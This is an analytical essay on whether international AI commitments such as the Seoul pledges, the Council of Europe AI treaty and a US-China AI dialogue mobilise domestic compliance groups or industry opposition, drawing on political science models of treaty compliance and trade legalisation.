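# Do International AI Commitments Mobilise Domestic Compliance Groups or Strengthen Industry Opposition?

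## What the commitments are and whom they affect at home

An international AI commitment is a promise about artificial intelligence that states or companies make across borders. Since 2023, governments and AI developers have made many, from short summit declarations to one binding treaty. They cover areas such as testing powerful models before release, warning other countries of serious incidents, and keeping people in charge of military decisions.

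No international authority can enforce these commitments. Chatham House, the London policy institute, observes that most international institutions lack the means to constrain the states or companies that lead in AI. Stricter wording would not give them those means. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a hypothetical treaty in which NATO's members and China cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and assumes that no party can switch off another's data centres. Under that assumption, a state's main reason to comply is the damage that a violation would do to its reputation.

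Finke is thinking mostly of reputation among other states, but governments also answer to people at home. Bowen, Broz and Schneider (2025), in *Domestic Politics and International Organizations*, argue that international bodies ultimately need domestic support to be effective. In their model, a "decisive coalition" of citizens who can influence policy chooses each country's position. This coalition may include voters, office-holders and firms that fund campaigns. Even a body with its own judges needs domestic support. The United States began obstructing appointments to the World Trade Organization's dispute system in 2016, and changes of president have not ended the resulting paralysis.

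Two rival theories describe how an AI commitment affects domestic politics. According to the first, the domestic constituency mechanism, governments comply because informed domestic groups can punish them if they don't. A compliance group is a domestic group that wants the commitment kept and presses for it. The second theory predicts counter-mobilisation, which is political effort in response to the commitment by those who would lose from it. Both can happen at once. Compliance means conduct that matches what the commitment requires, whatever the reason. A company that tests its models because its customers insist on it complies with a promise to test, even if no compliance group pressed it to.

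### The commitments and their legal force

The Bletchley Declaration is a non-binding promise by states. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed it at a summit in Britain in November 2023. They acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to work together to understand the risk. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi produced further statements, but none turned the declaration into law.

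Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, also called the Seoul commitments, in May 2024, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework setting a threshold for intolerable risk from a model, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below that threshold. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own threshold. The frameworks were due in February 2025.

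The governments of the G7, a group of rich democracies, wrote the Hiroshima code of conduct and issued it in October 2023. Companies choose whether to follow it. Since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has run a voluntary reporting framework for the code, in which companies answer a common set of questions about their practices and the OECD publishes the answers.

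The only binding treaty on the list is the Framework Convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The Council adopted it on 17 May 2024 and opened it to countries outside Europe, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The treaty binds a state only after ratification, the domestic act by which the state accepts it as binding. It enters into force only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. By mid-June 2026, twenty states had signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. However, the Council of Europe listed only one party that month, the European Union, leaving the treaty four ratifications short. The EU had ratified on 15 May, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention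 on Artificial Intelligence*. Each state may apply the treaty's duties to private companies directly or address their risks by other measures, so companies can lobby each government over that choice even after the international negotiations have ended.

The US-China dialogue is the newest commitment and the least settled. China's commerce ministry said in September 2026 that the two countries had held a first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Days later both governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which differ slightly: the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing promised it "in November 2026". (The White House calls it the Super Intelligence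 Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred name for AI.)

The presidents, at least, did hold talks in November. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides would advance the dialogue there. He wanted them to share good practice in testing advanced models and to set up the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards Bessent announced an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains it. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. It is unclear whether officials also held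 a separate session of the dialogue.

The Shenzhen understanding has low precision, meaning that it does not state exactly what must be done and by whom. An American group that wanted to hold the Pentagon to it would first have to guess what was promised. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview in which Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", a much smaller class. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi says that AI should always remain under human control, but that passage does not mention armed forces. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

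Chatham House's claim that enforceable agreements on AI are currently politically untenable for both powers still fits everything the two governments have announced. Its broader judgement, that rivalry between them had brought talks on global AI governance to a standstill, looks too strong after the autumn's diplomacy.

Two other instruments fall outside the strict definition. The EU AI Act is supranational law that binds companies directly in every member state, and regulators can fine those that break it. The White House Accord is a national pledge in which Trump and six technology companies agreed in September 2026 to voluntary internal controls and outside auditing, as the Associated Press reported. Both are still relevant because they affect many of the same companies. The Act shows how those companies respond when a rule carries penalties. It is also the main means by which the EU would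 carry out the Council of Europe treaty, so a company that succeeds in weakening the Act may also weaken compliance with the treaty, perhaps unintentionally.

### Who stands to gain or lose

Promises between governments usually reach companies through domestic law. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that before the channel could work, both governments would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. A two-line diplomatic promise would then become a legal duty for a few firms, which would have to hire staff and disclose embarrassing facts.

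A group's stake is what it gains or loses if the commitment is kept. Stakes depend on the commitment, and the table below assumes a fairly demanding one that requires testing, incident reporting and a halt when a model's risk is too high.

| Group | Stake if the commitment is kept | How the stake is spread |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers, which train the most capable models | Costs of testing and disclosure, and perhaps a delayed or cancelled model; some gain if rivals must bear the same costs | A handful of firms, each with a very large stake |
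| Smaller AI firms | Fixed costs that weigh more on a small budget; an advantage if the rules cover only the largest models | Many firms, with moderate stakes |
| Investors | Lower returns if products come late; less exposure to a ruinous accident | Large for major funds, small for ordinary savers |
| Chip makers | Fewer sales if a commitment limits computing power | A few firms, with very large stakes |
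| Business users | Later or dearer products; better information about faults | Very many firms, mostly with small stakes |
| AI company employees | Shares and projects that may lose value; safer work and more protection for those who speak up | A small workforce with large stakes in both directions |
| Safety organisations | Progress on the purpose for which they exist | Few groups, strongly motivated, with modest funds |
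| Unions | More say over how employers use AI, where a commitment covers work at all | Many members, already organised |
| The public | Less risk of accident and misuse; slower arrival of benefits | Everyone, and hardly anyone organised |
| Ministries | New powers and budgets for some; obstacles to trade or defence aims for others | A few departments, often opposed to one another |

The last column matters as much as the middle one. Concentrated interests, which are large stakes held by a few actors, tend to organise more easily than diffuse interests, which are small stakes spread over many. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose that a reporting rule would cost five companies $200 million each and would be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $3 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion, so the rule is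 worth having. But each company has reason to spend millions on stopping it, while few people would give up an afternoon for $10, especially since they would get the $10 anyway if others won.

AI safety only partly fits this pattern. Someone who believes that an advanced system might kill her has a large stake, but one more letter to a legislator barely changes the odds, so she too has a reason to leave the work to others. Finke thinks public support for limits on AI development is plausible in the United States and Britain, where polls exist, but people who express support in a poll are not yet an organised group with a budget. Safety organisations and unions matter out of proportion to their size because they are already organised.

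Compliance groups still face a large gap in money and information. Chatham House notes that the EU allocated €1 billion to enforcing and implementing the AI Act and that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. It compares these sums with an estimated $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026, and Tom's Hardware later counted about $725 billion planned by just four companies. Capital spending is not lobbying money, so these figures are a poor guide to political budgets. Lack of information is probably a more serious problem for compliance groups than lack of money. Regulators rely largely on what developers report about themselves or on access that developers grant voluntarily, and outside groups generally see even less.

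A group's type also doesn't reliably predict which side it takes. Finke expects organisations with an economic stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet whatever condition would loosen a treaty's limits, regardless of what the drafters intended. Finke also expects that some actors might fight to keep the limits after they had stopped being useful. A company that trails its rivals could be one of these actors, and it would count as a compliance group on the definition used here, whatever its motives.

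Ministries are also divided. WGCU describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as favouring the sale of American chips to China and Bessent as more hawkish. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department nonetheless restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Because the first AI dialogue took place inside trade consultations, the officials closest to it work on tariffs and export licences. Chip makers have good reason to watch those talks closely, even if nobody there proposes a safety rule.

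### Tests of attribution

Attribution means showing that a group acted because of the commitment. This is hard in AI because summits, accidents and model releases happen within weeks of each other, but three tests make it easier.

1. Did the group act after the commitment?
2. Did it invoke the commitment, for instance in a letter, a lawsuit or testimony?
3. Would it have acted anyway?

The first test is easy to apply, but a group can pass it by coincidence. The test can also miss real effects, because a company that expects a treaty may start lobbying before anyone signs it. It should therefore count activity from when the group could first have expected the commitment, which for a treaty may be years before adoption.

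The second gives better evidence, but it is more likely to reveal compliance groups than industry opposition. A safety organisation gains by quoting a company's promise back to it. A company that opposes a law has little to gain from mentioning that it once promised much the same thing, and will more likely talk about costs or competition with China. The absence of references to a commitment is therefore weaker evidence against counter-mobilisation than against compliance-group activity.

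The third test requires comparing what a group did after the commitment with what it did before, what similar groups did in countries that never joined, or what it did about risks that the commitment leaves out. None of these comparisons is perfect, because countries that join differ from those that don't.

In November 2026, within days of the Shenzhen meeting, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. She passes the first test. But in the post that VOA quotes, she was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, and asked how many more warnings from scientists and engineers lawmakers would need. She did not appeal to what Trump and Xi had agreed. She could have shared Wang's essay even if the two presidents had never met, so her call is poor evidence that the understanding mobilised anyone.

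## Theory: how a commitment can help the groups that want it kept

The domestic constituency mechanism is a theory of what an international commitment adds to demands that people can already make without one, such as a call by members of Congress for a pause in AI development. The political scientists Xinyuan Dai and Beth Simmons each developed an influential version. Dai's concerns elections and information. Simmons designed hers for human rights treaties, and it also covers courts, legislatures and protest movements.

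### Dai's model: votes and information

Keeping an international agreement usually helps some people in a country and hurts others. A limit on factory emissions benefits people who live downwind, while the factory's owners pay for it. Dai (2005), in *Why Comply?*, models this conflict using game theory. The government wants to stay in office, so it considers how each group will react before deciding whether to comply. Its decision depends on each group's electoral leverage, which is how much the group can change the government's chance of staying in office, and informational status, which is how well the group knows what the government has done.

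A simple calculation shows how these attributes combine. (The formula and numbers are a simplification, not Dai's own.) Suppose that the government must either comply or violate. Each group has *V* votes that it will withdraw if it notices a decision against it, and it notices with probability *q*. The government loses fewer votes by complying when

*V*(supporters) × *q*(supporters) > *V*(opponents) × *q*(opponents).

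Suppose supporters of compliance have 30,000 votes and opponents have 20,000. The opponents almost always notice when the government makes them comply, because they have to pay for it, so their *q* is 0.9. The supporters notice a violation only one time in five. On average, the government loses 6,000 votes if it violates and 18,000 if it complies, so it violates, even though the supporters outnumber the opponents. Then an international body starts publishing pollution figures, and the supporters' chance of noticing a violation rises to 0.7. The government would now lose 21,000 votes by violating, so it complies, even though nobody has changed their mind about pollution.

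An institution with no power to punish anyone can still matter this way, by supplying information about compliance, which makes the most difference to groups that knew the least. But information can't replace leverage. If the supporters had only 15,000 votes, the government would violate the agreement even if they noticed every time. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, describes similar limits in her review of Dai's theory. The pressure to comply is strong if the group that wants compliance is large and the agreement reveals a lot about the government's record. It weakens if elections work badly or if opponents of compliance dominate them.

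Dai illustrates the theory with Europe's acid rain regime. Sulphur dioxide from one country's power stations can fall as acid rain on another's forests, and in 1979 governments signed a convention to address this. The convention contained no sulphur targets because the polluting states resisted them, but governments added targets in later protocols.

Dai's later book, *International Institutions and National Policies* (2007), explains that the convention's monitors measured only aggregate pollution, and that the convention essentially relied on governments' own reports for everything else, including whether each country had made its cuts. This fits poorly with the usual view of international institutions, in which they catch cheats so that other states can retaliate. It fits better with the domestic theory, because campaigners could still see from aggregate figures that the air was not getting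 cleaner, even if those figures could not prove that a particular government had broken its word.

The case illustrates the theory better than it tests it. Patt reports in *Transboundary Air Pollution* that under the Second Sulphur Protocol of 1994, Germany promised to cut emissions by 87% and Greece by only 4%. The negotiators had set unequal cuts to bring sulphur down towards harmless levels at the lowest total cost. But voters who would punish a government for breaking a promise may also have pushed it to make an ambitious one, or to cut pollution without a treaty, so it is hard to tell how much the agreement added. There is also some doubt about how much the regime helped domestic groups. *1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, an assessment of the regime after 35 years, credits it with helping to reduce pollution but lists empowering domestic stakeholders among its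 significant challenges.

If treaty bodies do so little monitoring, someone else has to do it. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002) argues that states can save money by relying on the victims of non-compliance, provided that the victims can detect breaches at little expense and want to report them. Dai takes the idea from research on the US Congress, which relies on interest groups to raise "fire alarms" about government agencies instead of watching every agency itself. In many environmental regimes, non-governmental organisations detect the breaches.

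This arrangement is difficult in AI. People whom an untested model might harm usually cannot tell that the developer skipped the test, and may find out only after they are harmed. The developer's employees are much better placed to know. They are probably the closest thing in AI to the monitors Dai describes, who can detect a breach with little effort, although many could lose their jobs and shares by speaking up.

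### Simmons's three channels

*Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2009) explains compliance through domestic politics because other governments have little reason to enforce a human rights treaty. If one state tortures its prisoners, another gains nothing by torturing its own in reply, and may not want to offend an ally or trading partner by complaining. The citizens whom the treaty protects have the strongest reason to demand compliance. AI commitments are different because a government that limits its own AI developers will care a great deal about whether its rivals do the same. Domestic pressure is therefore only one possible source of compliance with an AI treaty, and a government may abandon the treaty if it thinks other countries are cheating.

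In the first of Simmons's channels, a treaty moves a reform up the national agenda without changing the government's preferences. A government that mildly favours a reform can ignore it, and nobody will read much into its silence. Once a treaty on the subject is open for ratification, silence starts to look like opposition. Simmons gives the example of a government that would like to keep children out of armies but would not have made this a priority without an international protocol to consider.

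Treaties also give the executive more control over the legislative agenda. Almost every constitution lets the executive negotiate treaties, so a president can use one to raise a subject that the legislature would otherwise have left alone. An agreed text may also break a deadlock by narrowing the options. Suppose that one majority of legislators prefers bill A to bill B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. They could go on voting indefinitely without settling on any of the three. Simmons claims only that this channel works on governments that already sympathise with the treaty's aims, and that it changes laws more readily than it changes what officials do.

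Litigation can work even when a government is less willing to comply. In some countries a ratified treaty is part of domestic law, and the Dutch constitution makes a statute void if it conflicts with one. In others, the legislature must pass an implementing law before anyone can enforce the treaty in court. Litigants also need independent judges, enough legal knowledge to recognise their claim, and someone to pay the lawyers.

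Even a court victory may not settle the matter. Israel's Supreme Court ruled that certain interrogation practices broke the country's obligations under the Convention against Torture, but also held that parliament could override those obligations, though it would have had to do so openly and face the criticism. The legal scholar Gerald Rosenberg doubts that lawsuits achieve much social change, and argues that America's civil rights movement was succeeding anyway. Simmons replies with research suggesting that litigation changes how people understand and express their demands. A lawsuit also needs only a few participants, which partly solves Olson's problem of everyone waiting for someone else to act.

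Simmons puts the most weight on mobilisation. People are more likely to organise when the expected value of mobilising is higher, which is the value they place on success multiplied by their perceived chance of achieving it. A treaty can raise both. It can raise the value by persuading people they are entitled to something they had never thought of as a right.

Ratifying a treaty can make campaigners more likely to succeed. Legislators who voted for a treaty will find it harder to dismiss a demand that they carry it out. The treaty also makes the demand look reasonable and gives campaigners new tactics, including lawsuits. India's National Commission for Women, for example, used the country's 1993 ratification of the UN convention on women's rights to press the government for specific programmes.

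A treaty may also attract allies who care little about its subject. Opposition politicians can use a broken promise to embarrass the government, lawyers may take an interest in a new area of law, and people who trade or invest abroad, such as a software exporter with no opinion on catastrophic risk, may want to protect the country's reputation. Simmons observes that a coalition for compliance is almost by definition larger than a coalition for the rights a treaty protects.

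### Why the largest effect may come in the middle

Simmons expects human rights treaties to have the largest effect on mobilisation in countries between stable autocracy and stable democracy. People in a stable autocracy have much to gain from basic rights, but the government will probably crush attempts to demand them. In a stable democracy the government would listen, but people already have most of the rights in the treaty. People in the countries in between have both a motive to organise and some chance of success.

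Simmons makes the argument with graphs, and a version with straight lines shows why it works. Let *x* measure how democratic a country is, from 0 for a stable autocracy to 1 for a stable democracy. Let the value of success be *a*(1 − *x*) and its probability *bx*. The expected value of mobilising is then

*ab* × *x*(1 − *x*),

which is zero at both ends and highest at *x* = 0.5. Suppose that ratification raises *a* from 10 to 12 and *b* from 0.8 to 0.9. The product *ab* rises from 8 to 10.8, so the expected value of mobilising rises by 2.8*x*(1 − *x*). That is a gain of 0.7 in the middle, but only about 0.25 at *x* = 0.1 or *x* = 0.9. Simmons's statistical results also show the improvement concentrated in the middle group.

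It is unclear whether AI commitments would follow the same curve. Simmons restricts the prediction to civil and political rights, which stable democracies mostly protected before they ratified anything, but these countries did not already have compulsory safety tests for frontier models. In a democracy with independent courts but no equivalent law, a binding AI treaty could give citizens a good chance of winning new protections. The treaty would add less in the EU, where the AI Act already imposes many duties on developers. The important variable for AI may therefore be the extent of existing domestic law rather than the level of democracy.

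### A company pledge and a treaty compared

Dai's and Simmons's arguments together require four conditions. People must be able to recognise the obligation and see whether anyone is keeping it. Some group must have a stake in compliance, and that group must be able to act through a court, an election or a legislature. The table applies these conditions to the Seoul commitments and to the Council of Europe's AI treaty, assuming the treaty is in force and a state has ratified it.

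| Condition | Seoul commitments | Council of Europe treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable obligation | Clear on publishing a framework; vague on when to stop, since each company sets its own threshold | Binding on the state, which may choose how to deal with private companies |
| Observable conduct | Outsiders can read the framework but can rarely see the tests or the decisions behind a release | Outsiders can see new laws; they can see what companies do only if those laws require disclosure |
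| Group with a stake | Safety organisations, some employees, and perhaps customers and rival firms | The same groups, with lawyers and people who value the country's reputation as likely allies |
| Court, election or legislature | No direct route; legislators can turn the promise into law | Elections and the legislature, and the courts if domestic law allows |

The pledge meets the first condition surprisingly well, because anyone could check after the deadline whether a company had published its framework. It is harder to show that a state has broken a promise to address private companies' risks by "other measures". Simmons notes that governments usually choose treaties when they want precision, but that treaties can be imprecise and other instruments can be precise. Treaties can also contain weak duties. In her 2010 review, Simmons distinguishes provisions that say "must" from those that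 say only "should".

Neither instrument makes compliance easy to observe. The OECD's reports under the Hiroshima code rely on companies to describe their own conduct, much as the acid rain regime relied on self-reporting. Self-reports are still useful because an employee or journalist can contradict a specific false statement. But a compliance group that relies on them will mostly learn what companies choose to disclose.

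The treaty's main advantage is in the last condition. Voters can't remove a chief executive, and a voluntary pledge does not by itself give the public a right to sue. Simmons bases her theory on explicit, public and lawlike promises by public authorities, and a company pledge is not one. She accepts that non-binding agreements can also raise expectations, and mentions the "Helsinki effect", in which dissidents held the Soviet Union and its allies to the non-binding human rights promises they had made in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The Seoul commitments could work similarly. A legislator who wants to require safety frameworks can point out that the companies have already agreed to publish them, which makes it harder for the companies to call the requirement impractical.

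The treaty's advantage is mostly hypothetical for now, because Simmons's argument depends on ratification and most signatories, including the United States, have only signed. Senators who have never voted for the treaty have not committed themselves to it, so an American safety group can't yet use it the way India's women's commission used its convention.

Ratification might not let people enforce a commitment in court either. When the United States ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, it declared that the substantive articles were not self-executing, meaning people could not enforce them in American courts without further legislation. Simmons also finds that countries with a stronger rule of law are more likely to attach reservations, which are statements that limit what a state accepts. A government that expects its judges to enforce a treaty has more reason to read the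 text carefully, so the countries with the most useful courts may also be the ones where litigants can enforce the least of the treaty.

### Objections and replies

Perhaps the countries that comply would have behaved the same way without a commitment. Duck of Minerva's *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013) points out that states are unlikely to join institutions that demand things they don't intend to do, so a high compliance rate is by itself weak evidence that commitments change behaviour. Simmons replies that a willing government may still act sooner because a treaty has changed its agenda. Simmons also argues that some governments ratify strategically, hoping for praise and expecting no consequences, but can't control what happens later. Chile ratified the Convention against Torture under Augusto Pinochet, and Simmons notes that later governments used it to hold him accountable.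 A company pledge is less likely to have such lasting effects, because new managers can withdraw it.

The theory is harder to apply to one-party states. Dai's 2005 model relies on elections, and Simmons expects little mobilisation in a stable autocracy, because the government controls the courts and is ready to repress opponents. Such a government may also find it easier to make promises it doesn't intend to keep. Simmons expects more meaningless ratifications where information is poor, because they are harder to expose.

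A partial reply is the political scientist Kevin O'Brien's idea of "rightful resistance", which Simmons uses. People criticise a government by citing its own laws and promises, and this works best when officials disagree among themselves and some of them welcome the pressure. Chinese officials also respond to the public in some settings. Distelhorst and Hou (2017) analysed official responses to more than 1,200 realistic appeals sent through the "Mayor's Mailbox", a system for contacting local officials, and found it about as responsive as similar institutions in democracies. But answering a request for help is easy for a local official, so this is weak evidence that Beijing would restrain a strategic technology because citizens had quoted an international promise. If a commitment does have domestic force in China, it probably works mainly through ministries and expert advisers. Whether anyone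 there has used one in this way is an empirical question.

Dai herself raises the most important objection in *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (2006), which drops the assumption that everyone in a democracy benefits from compliance. In this later model, elections make politicians more accountable, but whether this leads to more compliance or less depends on how strong and well informed the competing groups are. If closer elections double the number of votes that each group can swing, both sides of the earlier inequality double. The government then has a stronger incentive to do what the more powerful side already wanted, even if that means breaking the agreement.

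This refines the domestic constituency mechanism, but informed groups can still make a government comply if they have enough leverage. Voters' power to punish politicians who break a commitment doesn't guarantee that a democracy will keep it. In the United States, the voters and donors who matter most to a politician might punish her for keeping an AI commitment. The commitment could even make that more likely by alerting the people it would hurt, a possibility that Duck of Minerva credits to the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin.

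## Theory: how a commitment can rouse its opponents

People who stand to lose from an international commitment can learn from it too. Political scientists worked out much of the consequence by studying trade, where almost every agreement takes a protective tariff away from some producer. In *Legalization, Trade Liberalization, and Domestic Politics*, Goldstein and Martin (2000) considered how domestic groups react when trade rules become more "legalised", which roughly means more precise, more binding and more open to rulings by outside judges.

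World trade rules had moved a long way in this direction. Under GATT, the 1947 agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), a government could for decades veto a ruling against it. De Bièvre, Poletti and colleagues (2016), in *International institutions and interest mobilization*, report that governments gave up these vetoes during the 1980s. The WTO's rules of 1995 then added a permanent appeal body and wider powers to authorise sanctions against a country that ignored a ruling. Goldstein and Martin accept that legalisation improves compliance with existing agreements, but they worry that it could make the next agreement harder to reach, because everyone can see who will lose. The weaker GATT had been enough to sustain widespread liberalisation, so they want a strong case for going further.

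### When it is worth organising

Goldstein and Martin start from a group deciding whether to enter politics at all. Organising costs *C*, which the group pays whatever happens. If the agreement really does threaten the group's interests, organising brings a benefit *B*. The group can't be sure of this beforehand, so it estimates a probability *p* that its interests are at stake. Its expected gain is *pB* − *C*, and it mobilises when

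*pB* > *C*.

Suppose that a country has 100 protected industries and that a trade agreement will remove protection from five of them. Organising costs an industry 1 and is worth 10 if the industry is one of the five. If the rules are vague, each industry knows only that five of the 100 will lose protection, so *p* is 0.05 and *pB* is 0.5. That is less than the cost of organising, so no industry organises. If negotiators publish the list, *p* rises to 1 and *pB* to 10 for the five industries on it. All five organise, and the other 95 learn that they will keep their protection.

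The same arithmetic implies that a partly precise text can provoke more opposition than a precise one, though Goldstein and Martin don't make this point themselves. Suppose a leak reveals that all five industries are in manufacturing, which has 40 of the 100. Each manufacturing industry now puts its chance of being on the list at 5 in 40, or 0.125, so *pB* is 1.25 and all 40 mobilise, although 35 of them are not on the list. An AI treaty that refers only to "advanced systems" could similarly mobilise software companies that the drafters never meant to cover. A treaty that specifies a threshold of computing power would give most of those companies no reason to mobilise.

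Precision does less for people with small stakes. In the earlier example of a reporting rule worth $10 to each of 300 million people, telling someone that she will certainly benefit raises her *p* to 1, but $10 is still too little to justify an afternoon of campaigning. Precision mostly helps groups with a large *B*, or groups whose *C* is low because they already have staff and members. A safety organisation or a union can have a low *C* for this reason, and so can a trade association.

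Frontier developers probably meet the condition even when the rules are vague. There are few of them, and any rule about the most capable models obviously applies to them, so *p* is close to 1 from the start. They can still learn from a detailed text how large *B* is. A developer that expects a testing rule might not know whether the tests will take a week or delay a product by a year, and once it finds out, it might fight much harder or relax.

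### Before and after an agreement

Goldstein and Martin argue that better information helps opponents of an agreement before governments conclude it and supporters of compliance afterwards. In both cases, they assume that information mobilises the less organised side more.

Exporters have a reason to take part in trade negotiations from the start, because governments typically cut their own tariffs in return for access to foreign markets. Protected producers have less reason to take part before they know whose tariffs will be cut. A precise draft that identifies those tariffs therefore brings in more new opponents than new supporters.

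Once the agreement is in force, however, the threat of retaliation can mobilise groups that favour compliance. Suppose the United States breaks WTO rules to protect its steelmakers, and the European Union wins a case against it. If the United States does not comply, the WTO can authorise the EU to raise tariffs on American goods, including goods unrelated to steel. The EU publishes a list that includes oranges. The steelmakers were already lobbying as hard as they could. The orange growers had no interest in steel policy until they saw the list, and now they want their government to comply.

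Legalisation can also provoke opposition by changing a government's obligations. A firm may let an agreement pass if it expects its government to grant an exception when times are hard. If the rules allow no exceptions, the firm has to oppose the agreement before ratification because it can't get relief later.

Peter Rosendorff, a political scientist, argued the opposite in 2005. In his model, the WTO's dispute system lets a government under intense domestic pressure break a rule for a while, accept the penalty and remain a member. This flexibility makes more countries willing to sign the agreement. How much opposition a binding rule provokes may therefore depend on whether the penalty for breaking it is bearable.

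Cohee (2008), in *The WTO and Domestic Political Disquiet*, also disputes the general worry, arguing that the WTO had not become more legalised than domestic politics would accept and was unlikely to do so soon. In Cohee's view, it would become irrelevant only if both protectionists and supporters of multilateral trade decided that it no longer represented them. But an institution can keep the loyalty of existing members and still fail to produce new agreements, which was Goldstein and Martin's main concern. By 2016, De Bièvre and colleagues described the WTO as declining as a place to negotiate liberalisation, while its judicial arm remained resilient. This decline fits Goldstein and Martin's warning, although trade talks can fail for many reasons. Cohee did see one threat to domestic support, "judicial activism", and the United States later made a similar complaint when it blocked appointments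 to the WTO's appeal body.

Judges can also help governments avoid early opposition. Goldstein and Steinberg (2008) describe how WTO judges fill gaps and clarify ambiguities in the legal text, and find that their rulings liberalised trade in ways that could have met domestic resistance in negotiations. Negotiators could leave a clause vague, so that few producers notice it, and a court could make it precise years later. AI commitments have no such court, so a vague one stays vague until a legislature or regulator in each country decides what it means, and companies can lobby those bodies.

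This makes the line between "before" and "after" less clear in AI than in trade. The Council of Europe treaty lets each state choose how to deal with private companies, so a company can't tell from the treaty alone what it will have to do. Under Goldstein and Martin's condition, many companies would ignore the international negotiation and mobilise when their own government drafts a law. The same should be true of the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions. A contractor that sells targeting software can't yet tell whether its product is part of a "major military action". If officials write a definition, the contractor's estimate of *p* will jump, and we should expect it to start lobbying in Washington then.

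The premise that precision mobilises the less organised side more could favour safety groups. If developers already know that a commitment will affect them, and already lobby as much as they usefully can, a precise text adds little to their effort. It might add a lot to the efforts of a safety organisation or union that can now see something definite to win. Precision would then help compliance groups even before the agreement, the reverse of what Goldstein and Martin predict for trade. But this requires industry to be lobbying close to its limit already, and "industry" here includes chip makers and business users that may not have noticed the issue yet.

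The setting may also affect who lobbies. De Bièvre and colleagues argue that broad trade negotiations encourage firms to work through associations that represent whole sectors, because negotiators want package deals across many issues. A WTO case concerns one barrier at a time, so exporters of that product lobby for themselves and don't have to coordinate with everyone else. These exporters want their government to bring a case against a foreign barrier, whereas the orange growers in the example above want theirs to obey a ruling. If the argument carries over, a summit covering many issues, from chips to copyright, would draw in general technology associations, while a dispute over one safety test would draw in the few developers that have to run it.

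### What could replace trade retaliation

Goldstein and Martin's second effect depends on retaliation. The orange growers support compliance because retaliation would put their sales at risk. No existing AI commitment puts anyone's sales at risk in this way, though a few substitutes for retaliation are possible.

Countries could close their markets to AI products from a state that breaks an agreement, but this often wouldn't give a new group a reason to push for compliance. In the trade example, steelmakers gain from the violation while retaliation hurts orange growers, who then have a reason to oppose it. In AI, the developers that gain from skipping a safety rule are often the same ones that sell abroad. The threat of losing foreign customers may still persuade them to comply, but a developer that foresees this before ratification has one more reason to oppose the treaty.

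Retaliation against other products would avoid this problem. The first US-China dialogue on AI took place inside trade consultations, so officials could in principle link an AI promise to tariffs or export licences. The threat would need to be specific, because if Beijing warned only that some American exporters would suffer, each exporter would be in the same position as the 100 industries with a vague agreement, and few would act. Governments might also trade away the AI promise for concessions on something else.

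A country could also withdraw a benefit that the agreement itself provides. If one side stopped reporting AI incidents, the other could stop sending warnings. Ministries and companies that run power grids or payment systems might object to losing the warnings, but only if earlier ones had been useful to them.

The last candidate is the ruling itself. In *Why Adjudicate?* (2012), the political scientist Christina Davis finds that the United States gets better results against foreign trade barriers when it takes cases to formal dispute settlement than when it negotiates. She attributes this to the legitimacy of the rules and to what legal action shows people at home and abroad about a government's resolve. If a respected international body publicly found a country in breach of an AI agreement, the finding might have some of this effect even without sanctions. Davis's cases don't settle whether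 it would, because every WTO ruling carries the possibility of sanctions.

Opponents can use legal rules as well. *Contesting the International Criminal Court* (2019) concludes that legalisation gave the court's challengers justifications for trying to narrow the rule against impunity, and also strengthened groups that defended the rule. A detailed AI treaty would probably help both sides in a similar way, since a safety group could quote the duty to test and a company could quote the definition that exempts its model.

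None of these substitutes seems as dependable as a list of goods subject to tariffs. For now, it seems safer to expect the first of Goldstein and Martin's effects in AI than the second.

### Chaudoin's contest model

The condition *pB* > *C* predicts whether a group will mobilise, but not how hard it will fight or how the other side will respond. Stephen Chaudoin models this response as a contest in which two sides exert effort and each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the total.

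Duck of Minerva describes the model as it stood in a working paper. An international institution first decides whether to signal the benefits of cooperation, for instance by announcing that a government is breaking the rules. Two domestic groups, one for compliance and one against, then simultaneously choose how much to mobilise. How likely the government is to comply depends on how much the supporters mobilise relative to the opponents.

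Chaudoin concludes that the signal is most effective when the two groups are about equally strong. If the supporters are much stronger, they would probably have won without it. If they are much weaker, the signal may make them fight harder, but they will probably still lose. *How Contestation Moderates the Effects of International Institutions* (Chaudoin 2016) applies the idea to Kenya and the International Criminal Court.

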